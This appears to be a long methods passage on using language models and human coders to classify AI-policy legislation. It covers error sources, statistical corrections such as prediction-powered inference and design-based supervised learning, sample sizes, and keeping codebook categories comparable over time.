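The study also found that neither high accuracy nor careful prompting removed the risk. These weren't legal tasks, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the 31% isn't an estimate for a tracker built today. However, classifying how a text frames an issue was among the riskiest tasks, and it is rather like rating how thoroughly a bill "covers" a risk. Human coding is imperfect too, since tests that used only 1,000 human-labelled texts reached wrong conclusions about 20% of the time.

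Similar problems arise outside social science. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) examines why developers later change code that AI agents have written. It compares keyword rules, which some earlier studies had used to sort the reasons, with three language models and 618 labels assigned by hand. The keyword rules falsely suggested that people changed code from Devin, an autonomous coding agent, for different reasons than human-written code. Neither the language models nor the hand labels showed this difference.

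### How the failures show up, and how to test for them

Keyword matching inflates the counts of categories whose names contain common legal words, as it did for "governance failure". It can also miss cases. According to learnbydoingwithsteven, the MIT model identifies sectors accurately only when documents use explicit sector terms, so it might not classify a rule about "lenders" as finance. To test whether a model is matching keywords, a team can write pairs of provisions that use the same keywords but differ in what they require, such as a duty to test a model and a duty to hand over existing test results, and check whether the model gives both the same code.

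A model that misses a cross-reference records duties that are too broad, such as Colorado's notice duty without its health-care exemption, or duties that don't exist. AGORA's segment tags ignore definitions and cross-references, so training or testing a model on those tags rewards it for doing the same. A simple check is to run the model on each section alone, then again with its definitions and exemptions attached. If the two answers differ, a person should read the section.

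**Sensitivity to prompts** means that two reasonable wordings of the same rule can give different totals. Suppose three colleagues each write a prompt from the same codebook, and the model finds 38, 44 and 51 evaluation mandates. The tracker should publish that range or improve the codebook until the range narrows, rather than pick the middle number. It should also test the prompt on provisions that nobody used to write it. Nenadic and colleagues finished their prompt before running the full test on their 120 policies, so tailoring the prompt to those policies didn't inflate the scores.

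**Errors shared between models** are harder to see because the models agree with each other. Semitsu and colleagues recommend combining several models or taking a majority vote, which helps if the models make different mistakes. If three models are each wrong on 10% of provisions, independently, the majority is wrong on only 2.8%. If they are all wrong on the same 10%, the majority is also wrong on 10%, and every vote is unanimous.

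In practice the result is probably somewhere in between, since models from different companies learn from much of the same text. A pipeline's design can add to the errors they share. In the Japanese study, a single model, ChatGPT-5.2, extracted the activities from all ten documents before the five models compared them. Anything it missed was missing for all five, so their disagreements can't reveal it. Reviewers therefore need to read some of the provisions on which all the models agree.

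**Silent model updates** change the coder without leaving a record in the data. Companies offer model names that always point to the latest version, and Nenadic and colleagues used one of these, "gpt-5-chat-latest". They recorded that it referred to a version dated August 7, 2025 for both their tests and their main analysis. A tracker that uses such a name every month for a year may have been coded by several different versions. A sudden change in many codes when the laws haven't changed is a sign of an update. A team can detect updates by having the model recode the same 200 reference provisions each month, and can avoid much of the problem by requesting a dated version. Companies eventually withdraw old versions, so the team also needs to save the model's answers.

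Reviewers who defer to a suggested code make a language model look more accurate than it is. A reviewer who sees "evaluation mandate: yes" with a plausible quotation may approve it after a glance, especially after approving the previous 50. A high approval rate therefore doesn't show that the model is accurate, because tired reviewers approve wrong codes too.

A team can measure how much reviewers defer to the model by planting errors. Suppose it adds 20 wrong codes to a batch, and the reviewers catch 12 of them, or 60%. If they also correct 30 of the model's own errors, the batch probably contained about 50 of those, and about 20 remain. This estimate holds only if planted errors are about as easy to spot as real ones, so the team should copy the model's past mistakes. It should also have reviewers code some provisions before they see the model's answer.

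### Where models match or beat people

Language models do some coding tasks as well as people. In Rahman and colleagues' study, three language models agreed with the human labels about as well as two people agreed with each other. The models' kappas were between 0.69 and 0.72, compared with 0.38 for keyword rules. The human coders had to judge intent from records of software changes, which takes some judgment but is less technical than reading a statute.

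Models also find mistakes that people miss. When GPT-5 and the human annotators disagreed about a Swiss or EU privacy policy, a lawyer on Nenadic and colleagues' team reread the policy. The lawyer found 21 clear errors in the human codes, just under 2% of the total. In one, an annotator had coded a policy as not mentioning automated decision-making, although the policy cited the relevant article of EU law by number. The software that Afane and colleagues tested on unemployment law also found provisions that government lawyers had missed.

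The privacy-policy result slightly overstates GPT-5's performance. Nenadic and colleagues corrected the human codes only where the model disagreed with them, so every correction either raised the model's score or left it unchanged. They would therefore have missed any mistake that both the model and the annotator made. They also publish the scores from before the corrections, which they describe as robust.

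Newer models will probably make fewer reading errors than the ones in these tests, but better reading won't help if the pipeline leaves out a definition, the codebook swaps two definitions, or a code is too vague for lawyers to agree on.

For now, a small tracker may get the most from a model by using it as a second coder. A person and the model code every provision separately, with the same codebook and extracts, and a lawyer reads the provisions they code differently. This costs little more than having one person code everything, and it catches mistakes that people make when tired. The lawyer should also sample provisions they code the same way, including some that both coded "no".

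## Estimating totals from imperfect machine codes

Some trackers cover more bills than people can check, so some of their totals rest on a model's codes. A model that is usually right can still produce a badly wrong total if the code is rare. Suppose a tracker holds 1,000 bills, 40 of which contain an evaluation mandate. A model that finds 90% of those 40 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 960 will report 84 bills with a mandate, 36 correctly and 48 wrongly.

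| | Mandate | No mandate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the bill | 36 | 48 | 84 |
| Model doesn't flag it | 4 | 912 | 916 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The model flags 84 bills, more than twice the true number, although it codes 94.8% of the bills correctly. Accuracy is not very informative here, because a program that always answered "no" would score 96%. There are 24 bills without a mandate for every bill with one, so a low false-alarm rate produces many more errors than a higher miss rate. The two kinds of error would cancel out only if the model wrongly flagged about 0.4% of the bills without a mandate.

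Only 43% of the model's flags are right. On a test set where half the bills contain a mandate, about 95% of its flags would be right. The 95% figure doesn't support a tracker's total, because it applies to a collection of bills where mandates are more common.

### Working back from known error rates

If the tracker knows the model's error rates, it can work back to the true share. The model flags 90% of the bills with a mandate and 5% of the rest, so if the true share is s, the share it flags is 0.90s + 0.05(1 − s), or 0.05 + 0.85s. It flagged 8.4% of the bills. Setting the two equal gives s = (0.084 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85 = 0.04, which is the correct 40 bills. The general formula is:

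true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It is exact if the rates are exact, but for a rare code it is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. With an assumed false-alarm rate of 3%, the tracker would report 62 mandates. It would report 17 at 7% and −7 at 9%.

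Error rates measured on other documents can easily be wrong by that much. The false-alarm rate depends on the content of the bills without a mandate. A model will rarely flag a highway bill, but it may often flag an AI bill that praises safety testing in its findings or gives a safe harbour to companies that test. A false-alarm rate from a mixed sample of legislation would therefore be too low for a collection of AI bills.

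Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how much the rates can vary. One language model marked other models' exam answers, and Fiedler calculated its hit rate minus its false-alarm rate, the denominator in the formula. The difference was 0.64 for one model's answers and 0.67 for another's on maths questions, but 0.18 and 0.53 on biology questions. Using one set of rates for both models in biology led to the confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

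Error rates can be too imprecise even when they are measured on the right documents. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses this correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar points, and acknowledges that its error rates may not carry over to pairs of human reviewers. Its automatic judge wrongly matched three of 94 dissimilar pairs, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from 0.7% to 9%. In the example of 1,000 bills, the number of mandates could then be anywhere from zero to about 86.

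### Correcting with a random sample

A safer method measures the model's errors on the tracker's own bills. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, turned an old idea from survey statistics into a general method for machine predictions. People code a random sample of the bills, and the tracker subtracts the model's average error in that sample from its share for the whole collection:

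corrected share = machine share, all bills − (machine share, sample − human share, sample)

Suppose people read 250 random bills, and the sample happens to mirror the collection exactly. It contains ten mandates. The model flagged nine of them and 12 other bills, so it flagged 8.4% of the sample, while people found mandates in 4.0%. The model also flagged 8.4% of the collection, so the corrected share is 8.4 − (8.4 − 4.0) = 4.0%. This correction doesn't require assuming anything about why the model makes mistakes, or that it makes them at the same rate elsewhere.

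The sample must be separate from the bills used to write the prompt, as in any test of a prompt. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) notes that the method is valid only if the predictions don't depend on the data used to correct them. Otherwise the measured error will be too small, and the total will keep some of its bias.

It is also a mistake to correct the machine codes only for the bills that people have read. *Large Language Model Hacking* includes this among the approaches it compares. In the example, this approach removes the sample's 12 false alarms and adds the one mandate the machine missed, so the tracker would report 73 mandates, but the other 750 bills still contain 36 false alarms.

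### Three uses of 250 readings

The tracker could also ignore the model and use only what people found in the random sample. Or people could read a different set of 250 bills, made up of all 84 that the model flagged and a random 166 of the 916 that it didn't. Suppose they find that the model missed one mandate among the 166.

| Use of 250 readings | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, model ignored | 4.0% | 1.9% to 7.2% |
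| Random sample used to correct the model | 4.0% | 1.2% to 6.8% |
| All 84 flagged bills and 166 unflagged ones | 4.2% | 3.6% to 6.6% |

The first interval uses exact binomial limits for ten out of 250. The second uses the usual approximation, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. That approximation would give the first method an interval of 1.6% to 6.4%. Compared this way, the basic correction makes the interval 14% wider, so using the model has made the estimate less precise.

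The cause is the false alarms. The human share depends only on how many mandates the readers happened to draw in the sample. The corrected share also depends on how many of the model's errors they drew, and the errors outnumber the mandates 52 to 40. If the sample had contained 15 false alarms instead of 12, the corrected total would have dropped from 40 bills to 28, even with the same number of mandates found. As a rough rule, the basic correction helps when the model's error rate is lower than the code's prevalence. If 400 of the 1,000 bills had mandates and the model had the same error rates, the correction would nearly halve the width of the interval.

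The interval in the table treats the 1,000 bills as the whole population. Angelopoulos and colleagues' standard formula adds a term for collections sampled from a larger population, which would widen the interval to between 0.7% and 7.3%. Accounting for the fact that people read a quarter of the collection would narrow all three intervals in the table somewhat.

The third method works best because reading all 84 flagged bills removes every false alarm. The readers confirm 36 mandates, and the only remaining uncertainty is how many the model missed. They found one miss in the 166 unflagged bills they read, which implies about 5.5 among all 916 unflagged bills and an estimated total of 41.5. The interval is lopsided because the total can't be below the 37 mandates already found, or 3.7% of the 1,000 bills. To match this design's standard error with bills chosen at random, the tracker would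 have to read about 680.

### Reading some bills more than others

The third method is a simple case of design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*. It gives every bill a corrected label:

corrected label = prediction + (human code − prediction) ÷ probability of being read

The second term applies only to bills that people read. In the example, the probability that people read a bill is 1 if it was flagged and 166 ÷ 916, or about 18%, if it wasn't. A false alarm gets a label of 1 + (0 − 1) ÷ 1 = 0. An unflagged bill that nobody read keeps its 0. The missed mandate gets 0 + (1 − 0) ÷ 0.18, or about 5.5, because it also stands in for unflagged bills that nobody read. The labels add up to 41.5. The full method uses predictions from a second model trained on the human codes. Egami and colleagues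 train that model on different documents from the ones it labels.

The correction works even if the predictions are very bad, as long as the team knows each bill's probability of being read and none of those probabilities is zero. If the team reads only the flagged bills, the unflagged bills have zero probability of being read, and the team will report 36 mandates however many the model missed. If it uses whichever bills its staff have already read, it doesn't know the probabilities.

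The method is weak here because misses are rare. With four misses among 916 bills, a sample of 166 has a 45% chance of containing none of them. The usual standard error formula would then give zero, as if the total were certainly 36. The exact limits give a more realistic range of 36 to 56.

This problem also arises in much larger collections. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of letting a model guide which items people label. One dataset had 142,404 card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent. When people labelled 2.5% of the transactions, the 95% intervals contained the true share of fraud 63% to 82% of the time for the three model-guided methods and 92% of the time for random selection. The researchers suspect this was partly because the model gave 39 of the frauds a probability below 1%, so they were seldom selected for labelling. A tracker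 team should therefore choose unflagged bills at random, not by the model's confidence, and use exact limits.

Human mistakes matter more here too. If the readers wrongly see a mandate in 1% of the 166 unflagged bills, they add one or two false misses, and each counts as 5.5 bills, so a lawyer should check every apparent miss. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) adds a second correction. Ordinary coders read the sample, an expert rereads part of it, and the expert's labels correct the coders' labels, which then correct the model's. The expert can concentrate on disagreements but must also have a known chance of reading each bill the coders agreed on. In the paper's simulations, this reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using the expert's labels alone.

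### When tuned estimators do better

The basic correction gives the machine codes full weight. *PPI++* (2023) adds a tuning weight, which can run from 0 (ignore the model) to 1 (the basic correction):

tuned share = human share, sample + weight × (machine share, all bills − machine share, sample)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for yes-or-no codes, when the model has coded the whole collection, the best weight is the share of flagged bills that have a mandate minus the share of unflagged bills that do. Here that is 0.43 − 0.004, or about 0.42, so a flag should count as less than half a mandate. With this weight, the 250 random readings give an interval of 2.1% to 5.9%, narrower than those from the plain sample and the basic correction. The paper also proves that, in large samples, the basic correction is at least as precise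 as working back from error rates estimated on the same readings, which gives 0.8% to 7.2% in this example.

*PPI++* claims that its intervals "always improve on classical intervals", meaning those from human labels alone. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that this holds only with many labels. The tracker estimates the weight from the same few readings, and errors in the weight add errors to the total. For normally distributed data with n labels, the correlation between machine and human codes must exceed about 1 ÷ √(n − 2) for tuning to help. With 250 readings that threshold is 0.06, and the correlation in the example is 0.60, so tuning should help. But mandates are far from normally distributed, and ten is a small number. In a test with 20 labels, Mani and colleagues found that the tuned intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. Estimating the weight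 on one half of the labels and applying it to the other half avoids most of this problem.

### Comparing states, parties and years

Machine errors distort comparisons even when the error rates are the same everywhere. Suppose 2% of one state's bills and 8% of another's contain a mandate. The model flags 6.7% and 11.8%, so a fourfold difference appears less than twofold.

If a model's error rates differ between groups of bills, its counts can differ even when the true counts are the same, as in the earlier example of two groups with the same number of mandates. Error rates that change over time can likewise create a false trend. If legislators introduce 1,000 bills every year, 40 of them containing a mandate, and the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 8%, the model's count rises from 84 to 113. False differences between parties can also appear if their members favour different drafting styles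 or if the model reacts to the sponsor's name. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) examines how party cues affect the labels that language models assign. A tracker can easily remove the risk from sponsors' names by deleting them from the text before the model reads it.

Regressions, which estimate how an outcome varies with several factors at once, have the same problem. According to *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), they are unbiased only if the model's errors average zero for every combination of those factors. TeBlunthuis (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, reviewed communication studies that used automated classifiers and found that most ignored this kind of bias.

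In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, the machine labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% intervals from a regression contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also tested their correction method on 10,000 bills from the US Congress that people had already sorted by topic. The regression tested whether a sponsor's chamber, party and ideology were associated with whether a bill was about the economy. Only the corrected labels and the human labels alone gave low bias and reliable intervals. When half the bills were about the economy, the corrected labels also reduced the typical error by 14% compared with human labels alone. This gain is useful but modest, and the correction's main benefit is removing the bias.

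The corrected labels can replace the machine codes in a regression. When error rates differ a lot between groups, correcting each group separately can also make the overall total more precise. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, show that separate corrections do at least as well as a single tuned correction in large samples. But each group needs its own readings. Spreading 250 readings evenly over 50 states gives five per state, which is too few to rank the states.

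### How many bills people must read

For a single total of a rare code, a good rule is to read every flagged bill, then enough unflagged ones to limit the misses. If people read r of the U unflagged bills at random and find no mandates, they can be 95% confident that the model missed fewer than about 3U ÷ r, by the same rule of three that applies to a search. So the number to read is:

readings = flagged bills + 3 × unflagged bills ÷ largest acceptable number of misses

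To be confident of fewer than ten misses in the example, people would have to read 84 + 3 × 916 ÷ 10, or about 359 bills. If they find one miss, the 3 becomes about 4.7 and the limit rises from ten to 16 misses. To get the limit back down to ten, they would have to read about 160 more unflagged bills without finding another miss.

When there are too many flagged bills to read, statisticians use Neyman allocation, which divides the readings among groups in proportion to each group's size times its standard deviation. For a yes-or-no code, the standard deviation is √(p × (1 − p)), where p is the share of yeses in the group. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) applies this method to human coding, and *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) extends it to individual documents. With 100 readings, the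 example's tracker would read about 41 flagged bills and 59 unflagged ones. With 250, the formula gives 102 flagged bills, but only 84 exist, so the tracker reads them all and spends the other 166 readings on unflagged bills, as in the third method. The formula requires a guess at the miss rate, and a team that guesses too low will read too few unflagged bills, so it should err on the high side.

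Comparing two groups takes more reading than estimating one total. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that, for random samples, a tuned correction reduces the number of readings by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between machine and human codes. That is 36% in the example, so 160 readings with the correction give the same precision as 250 without it. Suppose 4% of one party's bills contain a mandate and 8% of the other's do. By the paper's formula for two groups, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require people to read about 550 random bills from each party without the model, or about 300 from each with it.

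These formulas are least reliable for small samples. Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, found that both prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning became unstable in regressions with fewer than 200 expert labels. Design-based supervised learning was usually more accurate, but on one of four datasets it did worse than using the expert labels alone. Two hundred is therefore a sensible minimum for a regression on a common code. But only about eight of 200 random bills would contain an evaluation mandate, so to study that code the team should read more bills or use the model to help choose them.

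## Keeping categories comparable as laws and codebooks change

Category drift is a change over time in what a code captures. If a tracker reports more evaluation bills in 2026 than in 2025, legislators may have written more of them, but the codebook, the coders or the set of documents may also have changed. Even an accurate total for 2026 can't show a trend if the 2025 total used a different definition.

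| What changed | How it shows in the data | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The laws | New texts get different codes, while old texts keep theirs when coders reread them | Recode old texts under the same rules |
| The codebook | A jump on the date of a new version, mostly in the codes that the revision touched | Apply both versions to the same texts |
| The coders | A jump when a person joins or a model version changes, often in many codes at once | Have old and new coders code the same texts |
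| The documents collected | The overall share moves, but the share within each state or source doesn't | Compare only the sources used in both years |

Coders can also drift gradually. Someone who becomes slightly more lenient each month produces a slow rise that looks just like a real trend on a chart.

A change in which documents an archive collects can produce a trend even if every document is coded correctly. Suppose that in each of two years, 20% of an archive's new federal documents and 5% of its new state documents have an evaluation code. In the first year the archive adds 80 federal and 20 state documents, so 17% of the additions have the code. In the second it catches up on state laws, adding 40 federal and 60 state documents, and the share falls to 11%. AGORA could easily show this pattern, since the Emerging Technology Observatory plans to expand the archive's coverage of state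 laws.

Word searches have a similar problem. In *Studying Policy Dynamics*, Baumgartner, Jones and Wilkerson warn that keyword searches over long periods give inconsistent results because vocabularies change. The Center for Analytics and Innovation with Data counts 64 core AI bills in 2022, 328 in 2023 and 657 in 2025. The release of ChatGPT probably explains much of the first jump, as the Center suggests. But if older bills used terms that today's word patterns leave out, the early counts are too low and the growth looks steeper than it was. Reading a random sample of the bills the search rejected from each year would show whether it misses older bills more often.

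The date a tracker assigns to a bill can also put a duty in the wrong year. BillTrack50, a bill-tracking service, lists Illinois's SB 315 as introduced in January 2025 and passed in May 2026. Filing bills under their year of introduction avoids double counting. But a tracker that does this and codes the latest text will count SB 315's yearly audit requirement in 2025, though legislators may not have written it until 2026. A tracker measuring trends in duties should use the year of the text its coders read.

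### Evaluation from 2021 to 2026

Evaluation is a hard category to keep steady because legislators have required quite different checks within five years.

| Date | Law or bill | Required check | Who checks | What they check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | New York City Local Law 144 | yearly bias audit | independent auditor | a hiring tool |
| May 2024 | Colorado SB 24-205 | impact assessment | mainly the company using the system | a high-risk system and its use |
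| August 2024 (vetoed in September) | California SB 1047 | assessment before release of whether a model could cause catastrophic harm | the developer | a model |
| September 2025 | California SB 53 | follow and publish a safety framework | the developer | its own conduct |
| July 2026 | Illinois SB 315 | yearly audit | independent auditor | the developer's compliance |

The laws in the first and last rows both require outside auditors, but New York City's auditor examines a piece of software, while the Illinois auditor examines a company. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) correctly describes Illinois as the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, but a chart of "third-party audits" would start in 2021 with New York City's law.

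New York State came close to requiring such audits earlier. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that the state "initially passed" an audit requirement in the RAISE Act and later removed it, but MultiState reports that the requirement was in earlier drafts. Whether a tracker should count a passed bill with an audit mandate for 2025 depends on which account is right, and storing every version of the text could show this.

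California's SB 813 isn't in the table because it doesn't require developers to be audited, but it also changed. When Gluck and colleagues reviewed the bill in 2025, it offered a legal defence to developers who used certified auditors.

Under the codebook's strict definition of an evaluation mandate, the first three rows describe evaluations and the last two don't, so evaluation seems to disappear over time. Under AGORA's broad definition, all five count, so it seems to accumulate steadily. The count also depends on whether a bill was enacted and took effect. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting that its standards depended on model size without enough regard for where companies used the models, according to Xinhua. Colorado repealed its impact assessments before they took effect, so they would stay in a count of laws enacted in 2024 but never appear in a count of laws in force. New York City's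 law is the only strict mandate of the five that has ever applied to anyone.

Arnold and colleagues use wording that matches the New York City law as AGORA's example for "Bias", a risk code, rather than "Evaluation", a strategy code. Annotators can apply both codes, but one who applied only "Bias" would leave bias audits, the oldest step in the series, out of the evaluation count.

A single code for all these checks is enough for finding documents, but not for measuring trends, because its total could stay level even if company audits entirely replaced bias audits. The ten-field record already separates models, systems and organisations. Two more fields would record who carries out the check and whether they look for bias, dangerous capabilities or breaches of a plan. A tracker can then publish "evaluation" as a heading above several counts.

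### Which models a law covers

The legal definition of covered models has also changed. In 2024 the EU's AI Act defined general-purpose models by the range of tasks they can do, and presumed that those trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risk. California's SB 1047 used the term "covered model" and generally required both 10^26 training operations and $100 million in training costs. SB 53 kept the 10^26 threshold, defined a frontier model as a type of "foundation model", and replaced the training-cost test with a developer revenue test that applies only to some duties.

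In 2025 Gluck and colleagues described state definitions, including compute thresholds, as diverging. In July 2026, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* called the California, New York and Illinois laws "substantially harmonized". A code limited to laws that call the regulated models "frontier models" would miss the EU's rules and SB 1047, and make it look as if legislators first tried to regulate such models in 2025. Recording each law's own term, its compute threshold and any further conditions is safer. Users can then check which laws would cover a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, whatever term each law uses.

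A fixed threshold also covers more models as companies train larger ones, even if the law stays the same. This can change a study's sample. Schwab and colleagues include only places where, as of July 30, 2026, no developer had trained a model above SB 53's threshold. Canada qualifies because published third-party estimates of training compute put the Canadian developer Cohere below that threshold. If Cohere crossed it, a new edition using the same rule would exclude Canada and count fewer provisions, even if none had been repealed.

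### Splitting a rise into its causes

Suppose a code covers 8% of 2025 bills under version 1 of a codebook and 15% of 2026 bills under version 2. Coders then recode the 2025 bills under version 2 and get 13%. Five points of the seven-point increase therefore come from the change in definition, and the other two from differences between the two years' bills.

The net change in a code's count can be smaller than the number of bills whose coding changed. If there were 1,000 bills in 2025, version 2 of the codebook might add the code to 55 and remove it from five, a net change of 50. Reading those 60 bills shows what the revision did. Perhaps most of the 55 require company audits, which version 1 excluded.

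If recoding everything takes too long, coders can recode a random bridge sample, which connects the two series because its texts are coded under both versions. With 300 of the 1,000 bills, the 95% interval for the definition's effect would be about 2.3 points either side of five. The definition would then explain between 2.7 and 7.3 of the seven points, so it could account for the whole difference even if the bills hadn't changed. It would be better to recode every bill containing words that the revision concerns, such as "audit", and a random sample of the others, weighted to represent the bills left out.

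The recoding is also flawed if new coders did it, because they may have marked more bills than the original coders would have under either version. The same people should therefore code the old bills under both versions. The next table extends the example this way and separates out the sources that the tracker added in 2026.

| Bills | Codebook | Coders | Share with the code | Cause of the increase |
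|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | version 1 | 2025 team | 8% | |
| 2025 | version 1 | 2026 team | 9% | coders |
| 2025 | version 2 | 2026 team | 13% | codebook |
| 2026, from the 2025 sources | version 2 | 2026 team | 14% | laws |
| 2026, from all sources | version 2 | 2026 team | 15% | documents collected |

The coders account for one of the five points that seemed to come from the definition. Only one of the original seven points reflects a change in what legislators wrote.

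That last point may depend on the definition. If the 2026 team applied version 1 to the 2026 bills from the old sources, it might get 9%, the same as for 2025. The increase would then come only from company audits, which only version 2 counts. Both results are correct, and a tracker should publish both.

People who have learned version 2 of a codebook can't entirely forget it when they apply version 1, so it helps to have half the coders start with each version. A language model avoids this problem if the team runs each version in a separate session. This works only while the company still offers the same model.

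Multiplying all the older figures by 13 ÷ 8 could make them wrong, because that ratio comes from the mix of bills in 2025. A share of 4% in 2021 would become 6.5%, and the increase could represent company audits in a year when legislators hadn't proposed any.

### Categories that have lasted since 1947

The longest-running model for this work is the Comparative Agendas Project, a network of research teams that code which policy subjects governments attend to. It grew out of the US Policy Agendas Project. Baumgartner and colleagues explain that the American team revised its topics while coding congressional hearings. After about 10,000 hearings few changes were needed, and the team then worked backwards to 1947 with the same topics. It also spent more than two years reading footnotes in federal budgets to correct for changes in how the government classified its spending.

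Each hearing or law gets only one topic. Baumgartner and colleagues contrast this with the Library of Congress's index, which had more than 7,000 terms and let indexers attach dozens of them to one bill. That kind of index is good for finding bills but nearly useless for tracking trends, because it doesn't identify a bill's main purpose and indexers add new terms without going back to old bills. AGORA's tags are closer to the Library's index in this respect. A tracker of duties can give each duty a single action, but not each law a single code, since one law may require both testing and reporting.

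Fine-grained codes made later revisions much easier. The Policy Agendas Project's *Topics Codebook* (2019) records that immigration became a major topic in 2014. Where coders had used a narrow immigration code, the team only had to renumber it. The *New York Times* dataset had only major topics, so the team had to find the immigration stories among those coded as labour.

*Gone Fishing* (Bevan 2015) describes the same approach across countries. Fifteen projects had between 225 and about 450 subtopics each. The shared codebook combined these subtopics into 213 and avoided recoding wherever existing codes could be added together.

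In 2014 the American team kept two sets of codes in every dataset, one for its own codebook and one for the international version. It offers archived versions of older data on request. The Comparative Agendas Project's *US Codebook Revisions and Dataset Updates* (2019) lists more than a dozen datasets that the team updated for the 2019 revision.

Even this project has left contradictions in its codebook. Under the 2019 change log, every case that mentions abortion moves from code 208 (privacy) to code 202 (gender discrimination). But the entry for 208 in the same codebook still gives abortion rights as an example, and so does the 2022 version of the international codebook, the Comparative Agendas Project's *CAP Topics*. A new coder who follows the entry will put abortion bills in 208, contrary to the change log. Anyone who changes a code should check that the log, the definition and the examples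 all agree.

The Policy Agendas Project limits drift between coders by training new people on old data until they match the earlier codes about 95% of the time for major topics and 75% for subtopics. AI trackers could do the same by testing both people and models on a fixed set of documents. But the 75% standard is fairly loose, and if new coders' disagreements lean in one direction, a subtopic's count can rise or fall when staff change. For most datasets, two people code each item and a third breaks ties, which corrects many individual mistakes but not a habit the new coders share.

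### What AGORA's releases preserve

AGORA is better documented than most AI policy trackers, and it publishes numbered releases of its data. Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA Dataset* (2024), version 1.3.0, is a 13.7 MB file from October 2024. By June 2026, Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA Dataset* (2026) had reached version 1.30.0 and 37 MB. Each release has a checksum, a short string that lets users confirm they have the same file. Researchers can compare two releases to find every document whose tags changed.

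Both releases have the same general description, with no codebook version or list of revisions to explain those changes. A tag could have disappeared because someone corrected a mistake, the bill's text changed or the tag's definition narrowed. The documentation's "Major change log" has a single entry, for the initial release on October 1, 2024, although Arnold and colleagues wrote that year that they would keep refining the taxonomy. Annotators have a searchable record of past questions and answers, and publishing it with dates would supply much of the missing information.

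One archived release is also empty. Version 1.6.0, which the Emerging Technology Observatory published on November 5, 2024, is a 22-byte file, the size of an empty zip archive, so nobody can use it to check results based on that version. Downloading each release after publishing it would catch this kind of mistake.

AGORA's data can also show false trends because the archive adds documents before anyone has tagged them. Suppose it adds 100 documents, and annotators have finished 40 and given ten of those the evaluation tag. The true share of new documents that qualify for the tag is probably near 25%, but dividing by all 100 gives 10%. Users can avoid this error by filtering on the field that marks finished records.

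AGORA's switch from tagging whole documents to tagging segments can also distort trends. Someone who reads a law one passage at a time will probably notice more themes, so documents tagged by segment may have more tags. The data include the number of segments for each document, so users can compare documents that were tagged the same way.

### Stability or relevance

Stable categories keep a tracker's data consistent when political labels change. After 2001 the US government relabelled many of its activities as homeland security. The Policy Agendas Project kept coding airline security as air transport and the protection of crops from attack as agriculture, so those series can still be compared with earlier years. However, someone studying terrorism has to collect cases from several topics.

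A codebook that never changes can also miss the provisions that matter most. One written around hiring tools in 2021 would probably have had no code for a model that deceives its developer, so coders would have filed the most unusual provisions of the frontier AI laws under "other". The coding would be consistent over time but of little use for work on AI safety.

For enacted AI laws, keeping the categories relevant should usually take priority, because there are few old texts to reread. Hayden's review covered 276 state laws from three years. At an hour each, one person could recode them all in about seven weeks, far less time than it would take to recode more than 67,000 congressional hearings. Legislators introduce over 1,000 bills a year, so for bills, using a model and a bridge sample makes more sense than recoding everything.

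The choice also gets easier if the parts of the codebook change at different speeds. Questions such as who must act and whether the rule binds them can stay fixed for decades, while the list of actions grows. Splitting an old code is better than redefining it, because the counts for the new codes still add up to the old total. Revising once a year limits the number of breaks in the data, and retired code numbers should never be reused.

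### What others need to reproduce the codes

To let someone else reproduce its codes, a tracker should publish:

- the exact text that coders read, with its version and retrieval date
- the search terms and the list of documents that screeners rejected
- every numbered version of the codebook, with a log giving the date, reason and affected codes for each change
- the decisions on hard cases, linked to the provisions that raised them
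- for each code, the supporting quotation, the date, the codebook version and the coder, meaning an anonymous label for a person or the exact model version and prompt for a machine
- the coders' separate answers from before they settled their differences
- results from the bridge samples and the fixed test documents
- the program that builds broad codes from the detailed fields
- a frozen copy of all this for every total that the tracker announces

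The test documents are an exception. If they are public, a future model may have seen the answers in training, so the team should keep some of them private.

No tracker discussed here publishes the whole list. Schwab and colleagues come close on dates, because they tie every figure to July 30, 2026 and deposit versioned snapshots of their data. But the snapshots cover only documents, definitions and institutions. The records of individual provisions are available on request, so access depends on someone continuing to answer those requests.

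A team can test its package by having an outsider use it to code 50 provisions without the team's help. If the outsider matches the published codes much less often than the team's own coders match each other, the coders are relying on unwritten rules.
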